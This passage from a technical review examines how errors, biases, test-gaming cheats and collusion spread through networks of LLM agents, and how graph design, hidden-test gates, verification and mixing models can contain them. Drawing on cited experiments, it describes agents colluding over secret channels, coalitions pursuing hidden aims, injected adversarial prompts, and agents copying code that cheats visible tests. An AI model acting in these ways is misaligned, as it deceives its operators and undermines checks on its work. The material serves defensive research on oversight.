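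*How big is too big?* (Tessone, Garas and colleagues, 2012) reports that changing the size of a large external shock by 10% to 50% altered the risk in its model only slightly, while topology, safety margins and the distribution of thresholds mattered much more. But these shocks were comparable to the capacity of the whole network, so they may already have been well past any critical size.

### What measurements leave uncertain

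A forecast is least reliable near a tipping point, where small errors in the response curve have large effects. Baumann and Starnini show that the network multiplies such an error by roughly 1/(1 − g), where g is the average number of further links to adopters that result from one extra link to an adopter. The error doubles when g is 0.5 and grows tenfold when g is 0.9. Close to the tipping point, even hundreds of queries per combination may not be enough to tell which side the network is on.

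In a bistable group, the forecast also depends on the group's present state. The hysteresis experiments showed that this state may reflect influences that have since disappeared. The operator can measure that state, but if the group is close to the tipping point, chance may still decide the outcome. The best possible forecast might then be a 60% chance that nearly every agent adopts and a 40% chance that almost none does.

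Hidden differences in thresholds are harder to deal with, because an average response curve does not reveal them, yet one person's threshold decided the outcome in Granovetter's crowd. Averaging across tasks can also mislead an operator. Suppose an error passes to a contact 80% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the rest, and each adopter meets two new agents. On the first half, the reproduction number is 1.6, so the error can spread. Averaged over all tasks, the chance of transmission is 40% and the reproduction number is 0.8, so an operator who relied on the average would expect the error to die out. Operators should therefore simulate each kind of task separately before combining the results.

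A long record without failures is weak evidence that a network is far from a tipping point, because agents with high thresholds and agents just short of their thresholds behave the same way until something triggers them. If 300 independent test runs produce no cascade, the chance of one could still be as high as about 1% per run, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to the tasks, prompts and numbers of starters that the operator tested.

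## Designing communication structures to contain cascades

When a forecast shows too much risk, an operator can change either the links between agents or what the agents send and accept. The table compares five changes to the graph. "Helps" means that a cascade becomes smaller, slower or less likely.

| Change to the graph | Simple contagion | Complex contagion | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer links | Helps if each link carries a fixed exposure. Does nothing to early growth if each sender has a fixed message budget. | Helps if agents need a fixed number of adopting contacts. Can harm if they need a share. | Helps if members must talk to agree. Does nothing if they can watch one another's actions. |
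| More clustering, same number of links | Helps, because adopters keep reaching agents that have already adopted. | Often harms, because neighbours reinforce one another. | Probably harms, because members can watch one another for defections. |
| Fewer long ties, without replacing them | Helps, because the state has to travel step by step. | Does little under a strict threshold. Helps if agents sometimes adopt after one contact. | Helps against plans that span several teams. Does nothing within a team. |
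| An intermediary | Helps if it rejects the state. Harms if it accepts and broadcasts it. | Helps if workers need two sources, since each reads only one agent. Harms if they need a share. | Helps if it refuses to join. Harms if it joins. |
| A committee instead of a chain | Helps, because members no longer read one another. The judge can still accept an error. | Helps among members, but several mistaken members can convince the judge together. | Helps if members cannot agree beforehand. Does nothing if shared training leads them to the same choice. |

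The collusion column is the least certain, because it relies mostly on reasoning from the pricing experiments and similar tests.

Cutting links can backfire when agents respond to the share of their contacts who hold a claim, because each mistaken contact then makes up a larger share. The extreme case is a worker that reads only an intermediary, such as its supervisor, and so gets everything from one source.

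Intermediaries can also distort honest information. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Kurni, 2026) studies how much a team lead must pass upwards to preserve the majority's verdict. Suppose three teams of three vote on whether to release some code. Two teams vote 2–1 in favour and the third votes 3–0 against, so the overall count is 5–4 against. If each lead reports only its team's verdict, the result becomes 2–1 in favour. Reporting the vote counts avoids this reversal.

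Removing links does little to prevent collusion unless it removes the link the colluders use. In all 31 games that Zeng and Rudzicz analysed for message content, a pair of agents used its secret channel to plan together. An agent's role can also matter. *Colosseum* found that coalitions in a simulated hospital achieved their hidden aims more reliably when they included the agent that handed out shared resources. An intermediary with that much control needs closer checking than the workers do.

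### How right and wrong answers travel

Links carry useful information as well as errors. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. Six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles answered multiple-choice questions together. The researchers made one agent give a wrong answer on 500 questions that the group had answered correctly, and gave one agent the right answer on 500 questions that the group had answered wrongly. They tested graphs ranging from all-to-all to a chain and checked whether the group's final answer flipped.

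A wrong answer had up to 19% less measured effect in the chain than in the all-to-all network, while a right answer had 10.5% more in the all-to-all network than in the chain. These percentages probably understate the difference in how often one agent changed the outcome, because the measure divides each agent's effect by the square root of its number of links. If one agent were equally likely to flip the answer in both networks, the chain would score about 1.8 times as high.

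Accuracy was highest at intermediate densities, and Shen and colleagues conclude that moderately sparse graphs usually work best. But each agent has more influence in a dense network, whether it is right or wrong. The best density should therefore depend on how often the influential agents are right, which the graph does not show.

Their method for learning a graph, EIB-Learner, tries to take this into account by choosing different links for each question:

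1. Two neural networks read the question and each agent's role. One simulates messages moving along a chain, and the other simulates messages in an all-to-all graph.
2. Each network gives every pair of agents a score between 0 and 1.
3. A third network decides from the question how much weight each set of scores gets.
4. Software draws each link with the resulting probability.
5. During training on 40 or 60 questions, the method makes graphs that led to correct answers more likely.

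With GPT-4o agents, EIB-Learner averaged 91.4% across six sets of questions. An earlier learned method, G-Designer, scored 90.0%, a random graph 85.3% and an all-to-all graph 82.2%. When Shen and colleagues put an adversarial prompt into one agent, EIB-Learner lost 1.2% in accuracy, while chains and trees lost up to 11.8%. This seems to conflict with their earlier result that chains resist errors best. The two tests used different models and different measures of harm, and either difference could explain the discrepancy.

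### Testing learned and pruned graphs elsewhere

Other methods start with many links and prune them, mainly to save money. In tests by Shen and colleagues, graphs from two of these methods, AgentPrune and AgentDropout, did no better than random graphs of moderate density. Two studies from September 2026 suggest the same.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems*, tested five pruning methods with the same models, prompts and starting graphs. Across 20 combinations of graph and task, the methods lowered accuracy by an average of 0.77 percentage points, while random pruning of the same amount lowered it by 0.44. The methods' average was negative because of one failure, in which GPTSwarm cut a few links at a choke point in a chain solving school maths problems and accuracy fell from 94% to under 8%. The other 99 results averaged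 a gain of about 0.1 points. Only DAGP clearly beat random pruning. The tests used small models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may respond differently.

In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), eight agents debated for 14 rounds, each reading from two others per round. Accuracy averaged 76.3% with learned links, 76.3% on a fixed ring and 76.9% when each agent read from two others chosen at random each round. These differences are too small to favour any design. Stopping after three rounds kept accuracy at 77.3% and reduced the amount of text processed by 78%.

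Neither study measured containment, and the best design for accuracy and cost may not be the safest. Suppose one of eight agents starts with a false claim, and each agent accepts it after reading it once. In three rounds, the agents read one another twice, so the claim reaches five agents on the ring. It reaches about 6.2 on average when agents read randomly chosen colleagues, because the random links act as long ties.

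The strongest results under attack come from Fan, Tognoli and colleagues (2026), in *TodyComm*. Their system scores each agent on what it has written so far and redraws the links before every round. In one test, four of six agents began arguing for wrong answers partway through. TodyComm's accuracy on a broad exam was 64.7%, compared with 53.4% for AgentPrune and 46.0% for G-Designer. Training on different questions lowered its accuracy by about two points at most. Part of the lead may come from the final vote, because TodyComm can exclude suspect agents' votes while the other methods count every agent's.

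The method did not transfer perfectly. In tests with a smaller model, Fan and colleagues changed the questions, attack type, timing and number of attackers all at once, and accuracy fell to 45% in the worst case. The method can also be less accurate than alternatives when most agents are honest. With two attackers among six agents, it scored 61% on medical questions, while G-Designer scored 67%.

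Evidence from other new methods is mixed. In *TopoDIM* (2026), replacing learned links with random ones reduced performance by 5.6% on average, but the test used the method's own set-up. *GoAgent* (2026) notes that the learned methods it compares train separately on each question set, so good scores on several sets do not show that one learned graph would work on new tasks. *Taming "Zombie" Agents* (2026) found that every pruned graph it tested lost accuracy under attack. Its own method puts suspect agents on standby instead of deleting them, so they can return if they become useful again.

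### Changing what agents send and accept

An operator can also contain a cascade without changing which agents are linked, for example by having agents pass on evidence instead of verdicts. This greatly reduced errors in the credit committee calculation. Experiments show that pooling evidence can be valuable but that agents do it badly. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) cites tests of 15 models in which groups with the facts divided among their agents were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for one agent that had all the facts. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) found that evidence dropped out of discussions as agents converged. Software that attaches the original documents to each message may therefore work better than asking agents to repeat them. These experiments do not test whether evidence stops a cascade, and the recall-vote chains showed that an agent's reasons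 can carry bias.

More direct evidence supports making agents commit to a verdict before they read anyone else's. In *POIROT* (2026), agents tried to identify which part of their own system had caused a failure, and they were usually right when they voted alone. After they read one another's suspicions, the verdict changed from right to wrong in about half of the cases in one trading system, and never from wrong to right.

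Using hidden tests to contain the spread of cheating between agents is still only a proposal. The system would accept code only if it passed tests that the agents could not read, so a cheat written for a visible test would probably fail. The system should also hide rejected code, since agents in Vaid's experiments copied rejected cheats. Hidden tests would not help if they had the same fault as the visible ones.

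Experiments do support early warnings, which greatly reduced copying in Vaid's coding networks when they arrived before the system had accepted a cheat.

Agents can also verify a claim before repeating it. In the model by Niu and colleagues, an agent that receives a false claim adopts it at rate σ and rejects it at rate ν, so its chance of adopting the claim is σ/(σ + ν). If adoption is twice as fast as rejection, the chance is 2/3. Making rejection four times faster reduces the chance to 1/3, which halves the reproduction number. Their experiment did not test this, but *Colosseum* tested a similar measure. Having agents verify claims, instead of relying on messages, significantly reduced the misinformation that colluding agents spread. Auditing the colluders' private channel also reduced collusion.

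Checking everything slows the work, so Kurni compares checking close votes with checking at random. Checking close votes works better when agents make independent errors. If five agents are each right 70% of the time, the majority is wrong in 30% of 3–2 votes but only 1.4% of 5–0 votes. But if all five also rely on the same false source in 10% of cases, the majority is wrong in about 40% of 5–0 votes, and an operator who checked only close votes would miss every error from that source.

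Most containment measures also obstruct corrections. Agents that resist errors from their peers tend to resist corrections too, and a sparse graph delays both equally. On the ring of 20 agents, a correction from one agent takes five steps to reach everyone, compared with one step in an all-to-all network.

### Mixing models from different makers

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so an operator may want to mix models. Fewer agents may then start with the same error, and some may be harder to persuade.

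The evidence on shared errors is mixed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reviews two studies of software. In one, taking a majority vote among three versions of a program reduced average failures from about 387 to 131. In the other, combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors were independent. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) found that correlations between the scores of Claude, GPT and Gemini models ranged from −0.45 on a molecule task to +0.50 on a route-planning task, so mixing models should help much more on the molecule task.

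In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between models' errors. If k equally good models have an error correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as that of k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent models. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore only as reliable as about 1.2 independent ones. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that models from different makers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance predicts, so counting makers overstates diversity.

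Mixing models has also failed to stop influence between agents. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave one of four agents on a hiring panel biased instructions for two rounds. The bias spread to the others and remained after the researchers removed the instructions. It also spread when each agent ran a different model. In a coding task, mixed teams still approved some of the same kinds of security flaw. In these teams, every agent received the whole group's output after each round, so mixing might work better on a sparser graph.

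A model's response curve matters more for containment than which company made it. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in Vaid's experiments, so replacing some susceptible agents with it should slow the spread of cheating. But an agent that resists cheating may be susceptible to something else. Mixing models can also backfire, as in Lee's market, where a mixture of Claude and Gemini sellers colluded more profitably than sellers of either model alone. Hashemi and colleagues found that models less prone to herding did not reliably correct themselves, so a resistant model may do little to help a group recover.

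### A design choice for five coders

Suppose five coding agents share a record of their work. With an open record, every coder can read each submission immediately. With a gated record, software first runs hidden tests and shows only the code that passes. The following figures are invented, but an operator could measure each of them:

- Coders cheat on 2% of submissions when the record contains no cheats, and on 42% when it contains one.
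- The gate stops 90% of cheats and wrongly stops 5% of honest submissions.
- Each copied cheat takes two hours to repair, each blocked honest submission costs the team half an hour, and each check takes one minute.

In 100 submissions, two cheats arise without copying. In the open record, each reaches four colleagues and produces an average of 4 × 0.40 = 1.6 copies, and repairing the resulting 3.2 copies takes 6.4 hours. The gate saves 90% of that time, or about 5.8 hours, but about 2.5 hours are lost to blocked work and 1.7 hours to checking. The net saving is therefore about 1.6 hours, or more if the copies lead to further copies.

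The operator must first measure how much one visible cheat increases cheating, using the team's own model, prompt and tasks. About 80 trials with a planted cheat would give the cheating rate to within about 11 percentage points, and a similar number without one would give the baseline. At these costs, the gate is worth using only if the increase is above about 29 points. In Vaid's experiments, one accepted cheat increased cheating by 41 points for gpt-5.6-terra, so a team running that model should use the gate. An accepted cheat had no effect on Claude Opus 5.5, so a team running that model should keep the record open.

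The choice also reverses if the gate stops fewer than about 64% of cheats, so the operator should test it on known cheats. The margin is narrow enough that running both designs in full is also worthwhile. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) used individual agents' responses to predict how errors would spread through whole systems. Across ten subject areas, the predictions usually ranked the amounts of spread correctly (average rank correlation 0.81), but the predicted amounts could be far off. If the coders cheat just as often when they cannot see one another's work, neither record will help, and the operator should look for a fault in the prompt or the tests.
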